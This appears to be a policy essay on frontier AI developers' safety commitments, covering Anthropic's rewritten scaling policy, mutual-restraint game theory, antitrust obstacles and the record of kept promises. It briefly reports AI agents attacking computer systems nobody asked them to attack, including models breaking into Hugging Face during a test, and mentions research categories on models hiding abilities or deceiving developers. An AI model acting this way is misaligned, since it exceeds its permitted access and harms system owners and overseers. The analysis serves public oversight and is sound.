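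Anthropic's old policy required it to act when a model became dangerous, whereas the new one mostly requires it to explain what it is doing. Williams and Freund could not tell whether the company would pause even if it failed to maintain the safeguards it still promises unconditionally.

### The argument that rigid promises backfired

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite after pushing for it for about a year. He had worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies, so he was criticising a design he had helped promote. He speaks for himself, not for Anthropic.

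Karnofsky thinks the old policy worked well when its targets were difficult but achievable. Making models resistant to jailbreaks required many teams to cooperate. Engineers had to build filters into Anthropic's products, other staff had to handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked, and cloud partners had to run the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities. Karnofsky believes the company would not have reached the same level of protection without a public goal and a senior officer responsible for meeting it.

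Anthropic's leaders thought models had a reasonable probability of crossing the thresholds for the next levels within two years, and people generally understood the policy to require protection against state-backed hackers at that point. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve this in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make gradual improvements and hope that models would not cross the thresholds soon.

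Karnofsky also thinks the policy distorted Anthropic's judgement of its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have greatly damaged the company, with little benefit to the public. This created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure himself.

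This is valuable evidence, because companies rarely admit that their own risk assessments are under this pressure. A company can relieve it by reducing what it has to do after crossing a threshold, or by letting someone else decide whether it has crossed one. Anthropic mostly chose the first. In November 2026 it declared that it had met the AI research threshold, which fits Karnofsky's prediction that honesty would be easier when less depended on the answer. Nobody knows whether it would have done so if the old consequences had still applied.

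Karnofsky's other main argument is that the policy was never supposed to bind Anthropic irrevocably. Its text always allowed revisions. METR's original proposal suggested that developers leave themselves some flexibility in case others rushed ahead, and Karnofsky says that a substantial voluntary pause was never a main goal. He accepts that people could easily get a different impression and that Anthropic is responsible for this. He says he would have argued for a far less ambitious policy at the start if he had expected people to treat loosening it as dishonourable.

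Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would have alerted others to the danger. More than nine months after activating ASL-3 as a precaution, Anthropic still could not show that the risk was high. A company that paused on evidence like this might look deluded, and its rivals might find it easier to raise money and recruit. He thinks a pause by one company could be right in some circumstances, which he has described in a private document, but he has very little confidence that anyone could write them into a sound rule in advance.

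Karnofsky rejected the option of waiting to change Anthropic's policy until a model crossed a threshold. The old rules were distorting work every day, and a change at the last possible moment would have made it look as if companies drop such promises as soon as they become inconvenient. He also thought that moment might come fairly soon.

Some early evidence suggests that the Roadmap motivates people, as Karnofsky hoped. One of its goals was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match or beat all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company reached this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. It had only "moderate confidence" of success when it set the goal in February, so the goal was probably not trivial. The evidence is limited, however, because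 Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result.

### Why two GovAI authors changed their minds

Williams and Freund at first took a rather negative view of version 3.0. They thought that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Releasing such a model despite a promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. They expected that Anthropic would face much less trouble if it acknowledged the high risk in a Risk Report and justified the release there.

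They became more positive after studying the policy closely. They thought Anthropic could pause and fall behind, keep the promise on paper and use an escape clause when it applied, or drop the promise openly and add other measures, and they preferred the last option. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so they did not believe the public had lost much real protection.

Their list leaves out a smaller promise that Anthropic could have kept, such as pausing if it ever failed to maintain its ASL-3 protections, which it already knew it could sustain. This would be the kind of safety minimum that the work of Amador and colleagues supports. Williams and Freund do suggest similar measures, including minimum staffing or spending for the Roadmap's goals and a board vote before the release of models above a certain capability. They think these measures would make the company more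 accountable without burdening it much.

They also worry that some of the eleven other companies with frameworks like Anthropic's could weaken their promises too, without adding the reports that Anthropic did. Karnofsky is less concerned because he does not believe such a policy would make any frontier company slow down significantly on its own. If he is right, the rewrite exposed a weakness that these policies already had. But even a promise that a company will probably break has some value if breaking it is embarrassing, and each company that openly drops such a promise makes it less embarrassing for others to do the same.

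### The people who relied on the promise

Critics of the rewrite mostly accept that pausing under the old rules could have been a mistake, but they object that Anthropic had already benefited from the promise to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thanks the company for admitting early that it would not keep its commitments, but argues that it broke promises people had relied on. In his view, this makes it harder for others to trust Anthropic, and for developers and governments to trust one another.

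The most specific evidence comes from Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company in advance. He had been asking them about an earlier understanding that Anthropic would not advance AI capabilities. They answered that this understanding had been vague, whereas the policy was an explicit commitment that he should hold the company to. This is Habryka's own account, but some of the exchanges were public.

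A critic complained that Anthropic's safety policy did not make clear when the company would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were very clear and suggested that the critic had not read the policy. He quoted its promise to stop scaling or hold back new models if the company's safety procedures fell behind.

After the rewrite, Hubinger said that he had only been describing the limits the policy set, and had never claimed that Anthropic could not change them. He added that the approach had always depended on governments turning such policies into law, which he now considered extremely unlikely. Habryka compared this to a website that assures a worried user it will never share private messages, then a week later uses a clause that lets it change its privacy policy.

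Habryka's comparison is a persuasive answer to the critic's question about what Anthropic would actually do. It is a little unfair about the timing, since more than two years passed before version 3.0, and Anthropic changed the policy before it had to pause. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants the company to be accountable for having made the promise.

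The promise may also have affected decisions outside the company. Habryka recalls telling people who wanted America to beat China to powerful AI that China would steal the models. They often replied that Anthropic had committed to security that would prevent this. He thinks some of them would have chosen a different strategy if they had known how unlikely the company was to achieve that security.

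The dispute continued into the autumn. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the rewrite and a separate "frontier compliance framework", which Calvin said contained no binding rules about models used inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both as necessary for flexibility. He also listed decisions that had cost the company money, such as strict filters against biological misuse and support for a California safety law.

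Those decisions are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue for safety. They are less useful for predicting what it will do in a particular situation, which is the purpose of a conditional commitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, so the trigger for this promise is a change in the company's own beliefs.

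A company can still pause after dropping its promise to do so. Nine months after rewriting its safety policy, Anthropic suspended the general release of new advanced models, Eadicicco reports. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to say publicly that he was wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period at significant cost.

### A breach, a correction, or both

Anthropic did not break its promise if the promise was only what the text said, because the policy allowed amendments and Anthropic amended it before the duty to pause arose. But most people would read a right to amend as permission to improve the tests or correct mistakes, especially in a document that describes itself as a public commitment. They would not expect it to cover removing the pause, which Anthropic had singled out as perhaps the policy's most notable part.

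An honest correction should also respond to something the company has learned. Anthropic's first reason did, because it had learned that capability tests give much less clear answers than it expected. Its second reason, that governments had moved slowly, was true but not very recent, as Karnofsky acknowledges.

The third reason, that the higher security requirements were nearly impossible for one company to meet, is the least convincing as something Anthropic learned later, because some people had seen the problem from the start. Habryka says he repeatedly warned Anthropic's staff about it. Karnofsky also thought in 2023 that protecting models from state hackers would be unachievable if powerful AI arrived very soon. He supported the goal anyway because he expected companies to object to unrealistic demands, and thought that people could work towards it and "figure something out" later.

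An invented example illustrates the effect on people who relied on the promise. Suppose an engineer joined Anthropic in September 2023 because of the pause commitment and turned down a job that paid $100,000 a year more. By February 2026, the engineer had given up about $240,000. If Anthropic had waited another year to announce the change, the engineer would have lost another $100,000. The earlier announcement prevented that further loss but did not make up for the money already given up.

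The rewrite was therefore both a correction and a moral, if not legal, breach. It was better than leaving in place a promise that the company did not intend to carry out. But the company had benefited from the promise for more than two years without ever making the main sacrifice it required. The theory of time inconsistency predicts this pattern, which can occur even if everyone involved is sincere throughout.

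### Revisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, with four risk levels. Under that version, the company would release a model only if the risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The April 2025 version reduced the levels to "High" and "Critical" and removed persuasion from the tracked dangers, which OpenAI said it would deal with through its other policies. The new version also added research categories for less understood dangers, including models that hide their abilities or undermine safeguards, but these did not carry the same automatic requirements as the tracked dangers.

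Google DeepMind's revisions tended to add rules. Its first framework, in May 2024, focused on misuse and on models that could act or do research autonomously. In February 2025 the company added recommended security levels and an approach to models that might deceive their developers. In September 2025 it added a threshold for harmful manipulation, a risk similar to the one OpenAI had removed from its own policy five months earlier. This contrast suggests that competition does not push every revision in the same direction.

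Developers' safety policies had a lot of room for improvement even before Anthropic rewrote its own. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve developers' policies on 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that matched the best existing policy on each criterion would have scored only 52%. One of the most common gaps was that policies did not say which capabilities would make a company pause. The scores do not measure whether the policies had weakened over time, but they suggest that many companies had made few firm promises that they could later withdraw.

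### Making amendments harder to abuse

Even Karnofsky thinks revising a safety policy should be somewhat difficult, though less difficult than he found rewriting the RSP. By his account, people inside Anthropic discussed the change for about a year and showed drafts to some outsiders, but the policy took effect on the day the company announced it, so the wider public had no time to respond first.

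A notice period would give others time to respond. If Anthropic had been required to give 90 days' notice, counted from the dates its new versions actually took effect, the May 2025 change on insiders would have applied from 12 August. The company would have had to meet the old security standard when it activated ASL-3 in May, or delay. The July 2026 change to the AI research threshold would have applied from 6 October, so the August Risk Report would have used the earlier wording, which made it easier to find that the threshold had been crossed.

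Requiring notice before a rule changes delays the fix when a company discovers that the rule is too weak. Stricter rules should therefore apply at once, and only looser ones should wait. But many amendments are stricter in some ways and looser in others. Version 3.3, for example, narrowed the threshold for novel weapons in one respect and widened it in another. A simple solution is to make every amendment wait unless an outsider confirms that no part of it is looser.

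Requiring outside consent would go further, because someone outside the company could refuse a change. Anthropic has needed the trust's approval on a smaller matter, its choice of outside reviewers, since April 2026. It could extend that requirement to amendments that loosen a safeguard or raise a threshold. The company would then have to persuade someone whose pay and reputation did not depend on the next release. The arrangement would depend on that person's independence and knowledge, however, and Anthropic says there are no well-established organisations for reviewing its Risk Reports, let alone for approving its rules.

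A third approach would apply looser rules only to models whose training begins after the rules change. Each model would remain under the policy in force when its training started until the company withdrew the model. When training starts, the company knows less about how capable the model will be and what a delay would cost, so it has less reason to write an exception for it. For example, if Anthropic began training a model in May and loosened a security rule in July, that model would still have to meet the old standard.

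Developers could weaken this rule by retraining an existing model slightly and calling it new. The policy would therefore have to define "new model", perhaps by the computing power spent since the last one. It would also need a separate rule for duties not tied to any one model, such as those that depend on the overall pace of AI research. The policy could let a looser threshold for these duties take effect only after the company had published a Risk Report using the old threshold, so that outsiders could see whether the change had removed a duty that was about to arise.

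## Promises that depend on what competitors do

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's main justification for rewriting its policy in February 2026 was that the overall danger depends on what every leading developer does. A company with this worry can promise to hold back if its rivals do. Whether such a promise achieves anything depends on what each company would choose if it were confident that the others would hold back.

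### Two games

Suppose developers A and B each choose between racing and restraint, which means taking extra months for safety. The tables give invented payoffs from 0 (worst) to 4 (best), with A's first. The payoffs include everything a company cares about, safety as well as money. The first table shows a *prisoner's dilemma*.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
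| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by restraining. A therefore races whatever B does, and B reasons the same way, so both get 2 when they could have had 3 by restraining. A's promise to match B's restraint is not credible here, because A would gain by breaking it if B restrained.

Swapping the 3s and 4s produces an *assurance game*.

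| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A now prefers to restrain if B does, but still prefers to race if B races. If p is the chance that B will restrain, A expects a payoff of 4p from restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing, so it restrains only if p is at least two thirds. A matching promise can help by raising p, since neither company wants to break the promise while it expects the other to keep it.

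The more rivals a developer has, the harder it is to be confident that all of them will hold back. If it has four rivals, each independently 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all four will is 65.6%.

Enforcement can turn the first game into the second. If a company loses 2 points for racing against a rival that restrains, the 4s in the first table become 2s, and each company does best by restraining if the other does. The penalty only has to remove the gain from cheating, and doesn't have to make either company restrain first.

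Whether developers are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma depends on several facts. Racing while others hold back is more tempting if the winner would keep its lead for good, and less tempting if a catastrophe would harm the winner too. A developer also gains little by cheating if others would notice within a week and respond. A company just behind the frontier may treat the leader's pause as its best chance to overtake. The same industry could therefore be an assurance game for some developers and a prisoner's dilemma for others, and one determined racer may be enough to keep the rest racing.

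Anthropic has described its preferences as those of the assurance game. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes an essay from Anthropic's research institute saying that the company expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so. Felstead contrasts this with the 2023 open letter that asked every laboratory to pause large training runs for six months. The letter drew tens of thousands of signatures, but no laboratory paused, and none could be confident that the others would.

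### Anthropic's competitor clauses

Anthropic's 2023 escape clause about a reckless bad actor applied only in an "extreme emergency". The 2024 version covered a much more ordinary event, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. If it did so, Anthropic would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the danger.

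Williams and Freund point out that Version 3.0 reversed the starting point. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if rivals fell short. It now starts from weaker ones and adds to them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, because it then keeps the safeguards it started from, which are now the weaker ones.

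Appendix A of the current policy sets out three scenarios. "Highly capable" refers to models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

| Scenario | Evidence needed | Anthropic's duty | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
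| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

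When Anthropic is in the lead, it can keep its promise to delay without anyone's cooperation, but the length of its lead limits how long it can delay. If it were six months ahead and considered a two-month lead insignificant, it could delay for about four months. The promise to match careful competitors is the one designed for an assurance game.

Neither duty to delay covers a close race with one careless rival. Suppose Anthropic and three competitors are about to build highly capable models, but only two of the three competitors have strong safeguards. Appendix A does not require Anthropic to wait, because it has no clear lead and not every competitor is careful, even though this could be the most dangerous situation. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover. If it goes ahead in a high-risk industry partly because rivals pose similar risks,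 it must use its Risk Report to compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it did to encourage regulation.

These clauses may already matter, because Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met the AI research threshold. Dario Amodei had written two months earlier that AI was starting to speed up AI research across the industry. That makes it hard for Anthropic to have clear evidence that no competitor is close.

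### OpenAI's two clauses

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 included a clause similar to Anthropic's from 2024. If another developer released a model with "High" or "Critical" capabilities without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could lower its requirements in that area. It first had to confirm rigorously that this had happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

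OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The charter suggested a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger, and left the details to case-by-case agreements.

If OpenAI kept this promise, it would leave the race as the runner-up just when racing was most dangerous. But OpenAI itself would judge whether the rival was close to AGI and careful enough to deserve help, and a company near the frontier can nearly always find grounds to doubt one or the other. The charter also seems to assume a single clear leader, and if four developers are a few months apart, it is not obvious which should help which.

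### Judging safeguards from outside

All these clauses except the one about Anthropic's lead require a company to assess its rivals' safeguards, which are largely private. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. Outsiders also tend to see failures more than successes. For example, a trick for getting past a model's filters spreads online, but few people hear about an attempted theft that security staff stopped.

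A small bias in judging a competitor's safeguards can add up. Suppose two companies start with equally good safeguards, each always judges the other's to be 10% weaker than they are, and each adjusts its own to match what it sees. After five rounds, both have fallen to 59% of their original level, although neither meant to be less careful than the other. Promising safeguards slightly stronger than the rival's would slow this decline, but would not stop it if the misjudgement were large.

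Anthropic's upleveling clause works in the opposite direction, but it takes effect only after a rival adopts a better safeguard. Even then, Anthropic need not delay anything to catch up. An expensive safeguard, such as security against state hackers, may never get a first adopter.

OpenAI's condition about overall risk is sensible for some dangers and weak for others. If terrorists need only one unguarded model, a second adds little risk. But the risk of an accident grows with each careless developer. If each has an independent 2% chance a year of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one of five does so in a given year is 9.6%, yet each can truthfully say that its own contribution is small.

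### Would a careless rival take over?

The strongest reason for such clauses is that restraint by one company could make things worse. Anthropic argues that if a developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the field's pace, and the cautious ones could no longer do useful safety research. It adds that this has not yet happened but looks likely enough to prepare for.

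Felstead notes that each developer may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should continue development. If four developers all continue because each thinks it is the most careful, at least three of them are wrong about that.

A careful company that stays in front may make its competitors go faster. Amodei accepts that leading the field accelerates it, but argues that a leader can also start a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This changes the payoffs, because restraint now helps a company recruit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's approach draws others into two races, one towards better safety and one towards superintelligence. He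 adds that a company can set a good example from second place, and Amodei agrees that this works to some extent.

Anthropic's argument is sound for a company that is in fact more careful than its rivals and would lose influence by waiting. But the company judges this itself, and it profits if it decides not to wait. An independent comparison of companies' actual safeguards would help; the scores by Stelling and colleagues cover only written policies. The argument also justifies only keeping up with a careless rival, not extending a lead over one.

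### The September statements

On 12 September 2026, the heads of four rival developers endorsed a slower pace of AI development within nine hours of each other (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay at 10 a.m., Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12.30 p.m. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

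In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. Progress had sped up drastically since the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed giving outside evaluators employee-like access inside each company, then coordinating among developers in democracies, and then coordinating with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step at once, whatever its rivals did. Amodei also said that companies in democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China.

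These statements do not show which game the companies are in. In both tables, a company does better when its rival holds back, whatever it plans to do itself, so even a company that intended to race would have reason to encourage restraint. David Sacks, a former Trump official, suggested a tougher test by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know it was a bid for "regulatory capture" or an election stunt. But a company in an assurance game would also keep racing if it doubted that the others would slow down, so failing this test would not prove bad faith. Passing it would be more informative, and Anthropic's decision in November to pause the general release of new advanced models is some evidence that it will accept a disadvantage without a matching promise.

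### The antitrust suit

Six days after the statements, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California. They argued that an agreement to progress more slowly than the companies would under competition harms consumers and makes subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to the "shortcut" of collective restraint, but not to a company slowing down on its own. They also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several laboratories described intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally and called on the government to support a global effort.

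A joint pause by AI developers might violate US antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most of these agreements by the *rule of reason*, weighing benefits to competition against harms. But they condemn a few kinds as illegal *per se*, without considering the parties' justification. Felstead explains that agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause closely resembles one.

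Courts might not accept safety as a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more receptive to a defence based on catastrophic risks to outsiders, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

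The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a danger test, and others then pause development of similar models. The risk is low if each company decides for itself and highest under a formal agreement. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between, because one company's failed test would still hold back another's products. The features that make a joint promise credible, such as firm duties, verification and penalties, also help a plaintiff prove an agreement.

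### The request for a waiver

Amodei had anticipated the antitrust problem in his September essay, where he asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Senators had at one stage secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026).

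Officials were hostile to an antitrust exemption for AI companies. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, because the regulations could keep out challengers. He was giving a personal opinion, according to Godoy (2026) in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. Law360 reported the administration's response under the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a way to hold safety talks without an exemption.

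Antitrust experts were less dismissive of the underlying problem. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most members of an expert panel opposed a formal exemption but welcomed official guidance. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another objected to letting agencies weigh safety against competition, since they could then be asked to weigh many other social goals too. At least one would have accepted an exemption. Evan Miller, a practising lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already allows more joint safety work than the dispute suggests.

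### What a lawful mutual promise would need

A promise about safeguards is probably easier to defend than one about speed. Developers could each adopt a published standard, such as a minimum level of security for highly capable models, and reach it at their own pace. One of the Chamber's experts suggested using a standard-setting organisation. Answering Ferguson's concern would require giving newcomers a say in the standard and an affordable way to meet it.

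Companies would also need a way to learn whether their rivals were complying that didn't involve exchanging launch dates or product plans. An outside evaluator could provide this by publishing only whether each developer met the standard. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace, and compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

Before they started, the companies could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter or the FTC for an advisory opinion. The two agencies are also revising their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Favourable guidance would reduce the risk but not remove it, because state attorneys general and customers can still sue. Congress could offer firmer protection through a safe harbour, which an earlier article in Lawfare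 suggests modelling on the existing exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks.

Matching promises can also be hard to start. If four developers each promise to adopt a safeguard once the other three have, all four can keep their promises without ever adopting it. Each could instead promise to adopt it on 1 March if the other three have published the same promise by 1 February. Nobody would then have to go first, but four identical promises that take effect together would look very much like an agreement to a court. Felstead's analysis suggests that most of the antitrust problem would disappear if a law set the standard and the date, because obeying a legal duty is not a conspiracy.

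## Which promises developers have kept

Most of the promises AI developers have made since 2023 had no standard or date set by law, so their record mostly shows what they do by choice. They have most reliably kept promises to do something simple by a stated date, such as publishing a document, and least reliably kept those that required giving up something scarce. Conditional promises are harder to judge because few of the conditions have been met, and in the earliest cases the safeguards were ready, so the developer did not have to delay anything.

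### The White House commitments of 2023

The most detailed evidence on promises that applied immediately concerns eight commitments that 16 companies made to the White House, starting in July 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* converts these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. As evidence, it uses what the companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024.

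The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest, with 13%. The companies did worst on securing their model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of them scored zero. That commitment had three indicators, so 17% is about eight passes out of a possible 48, all of them earned by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

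These scores depend as much on what companies disclosed as on what they did. A zero means just that the researchers found no public document showing compliance, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. A company may also have good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights from theft. Some of the zeros went to companies that hardly develop models and so had few weights to protect.

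The commitments were also narrower than they looked. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful overall than the best then available, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company that never built such a model had few duties. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model. Many of the duties therefore applied only once a company built a sufficiently powerful model, although these promises are usually described as immediate.

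The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and earlier signatories tended to do better than later ones. Membership may encourage good practice, or large developers may publish more. The study can't show how much of this conduct the promises caused, so it recommends that companies report what they have done six months after making a commitment.

### Publishing a policy and handing over computing power

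A promise to publish is much easier to check. The developers who signed the Seoul undertaking in May 2024 had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish their safety policies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had theirs, and several others published just before the deadline. xAI released a draft as the summit opened and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that date and published the policy in August.

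The deadline therefore worked fairly well, but publishing a policy is easy, and the undertaking left companies a lot of freedom over what to write. Some companies promised little, as the low scores Stelling and colleagues gave these policies show.

OpenAI made a much more demanding promise in 2023, when it pledged a fifth of its computing power to a new team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to a fifth and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

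The pledge covered four years, and OpenAI did not say publicly how much computing power it would provide each year. On the most generous reading, OpenAI has until July 2027 to keep it, although the team it was made to no longer exists. Because the pledge was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, it would also have become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI's supply grew. For example, if OpenAI started with 100 units, gave the team five a year, and tripled its supply annually, the team's share would have fallen from 5% in the first year to about 0.2% in the fourth.

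Anthropic has done better so far with its Frontier Safety Roadmap. For example, it reached its jailbreak goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Most of the roadmap's goals are to build something, so a team can reach one without taking a fixed share of resources from other teams. OpenAI's safety researchers needed chips that its product teams also wanted, and had to ask for them repeatedly.

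### The 2026 accord gets its first dates

President Trump called the White House accord of September 2026 "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Dario Amodei signed it for Anthropic but told reporters it was only "a start".

Under the first and most demanding of its four layers, companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that the models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. Mascellino notes that three of the signatories had recently disclosed incidents of roughly this kind. The other three layers check these controls, and the board committee must also make sure that someone fixes any problems.

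For nine weeks the accord had no dates, so no company could be late. The government's AI task force began work in October and told developers to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On 3 December it met the six companies and agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

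- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By the same date, each will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

Outsiders can't judge compliance with the accord until the first of these dates has passed, and even then the test will be easy to pass. A company can meet it by hiring an auditor on 31 December, even if the auditor has not yet examined anything. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The deadlines also leave open what the auditors may see and whether they can publish their findings.

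Anthropic moved faster on the promise it made on its own in September. Amodei writes that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November.

### Triggers that called for safeguards

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It added filters to block help with biological and similar weapons and tightened security around the model's weights.

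Anthropic's researchers reported in a January 2025 paper that a prototype of the filters increased the computing power needed to run a model by 23.7%. The version customers used may have added less.

OpenAI made its first "High" classification in July 2025, for the biological and chemical capabilities of ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks. It did so as a precaution, since it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. It made its first "High" classification in cybersecurity in February 2026, for the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex.

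In all three cases, the company announced the crossing when it released the model. The policies called for safeguards before release, and the companies say they had them ready. This is how a conditional commitment is supposed to work, and the preparation took real effort. But these cases don't show whether either company would have held back a finished model if the safeguards had been late.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

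OpenAI faced a harder test while preparing a model called Astra. On 7 August 2026, the company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical cyber capabilities (Constantin, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, 2026). According to a summary by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社 (*OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？*, 2026), a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

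OpenAI confirmed on 18 August that it had slowed its work. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two causes. The first was "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold, which is weaker than a formal "Critical" rating. The second was that in July, during an internal test, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

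OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* adds that the largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt development after a "Critical" rating. Its actual response was narrower. It suspended Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls and resumed some of it once the controls were in place. This seems reasonable for a model that might have crossed the threshold, and it is the closest any developer has come to keeping a published promise to stop. But OpenAI itself judged how strong the evidence was and decided which work to suspend and when to resume.

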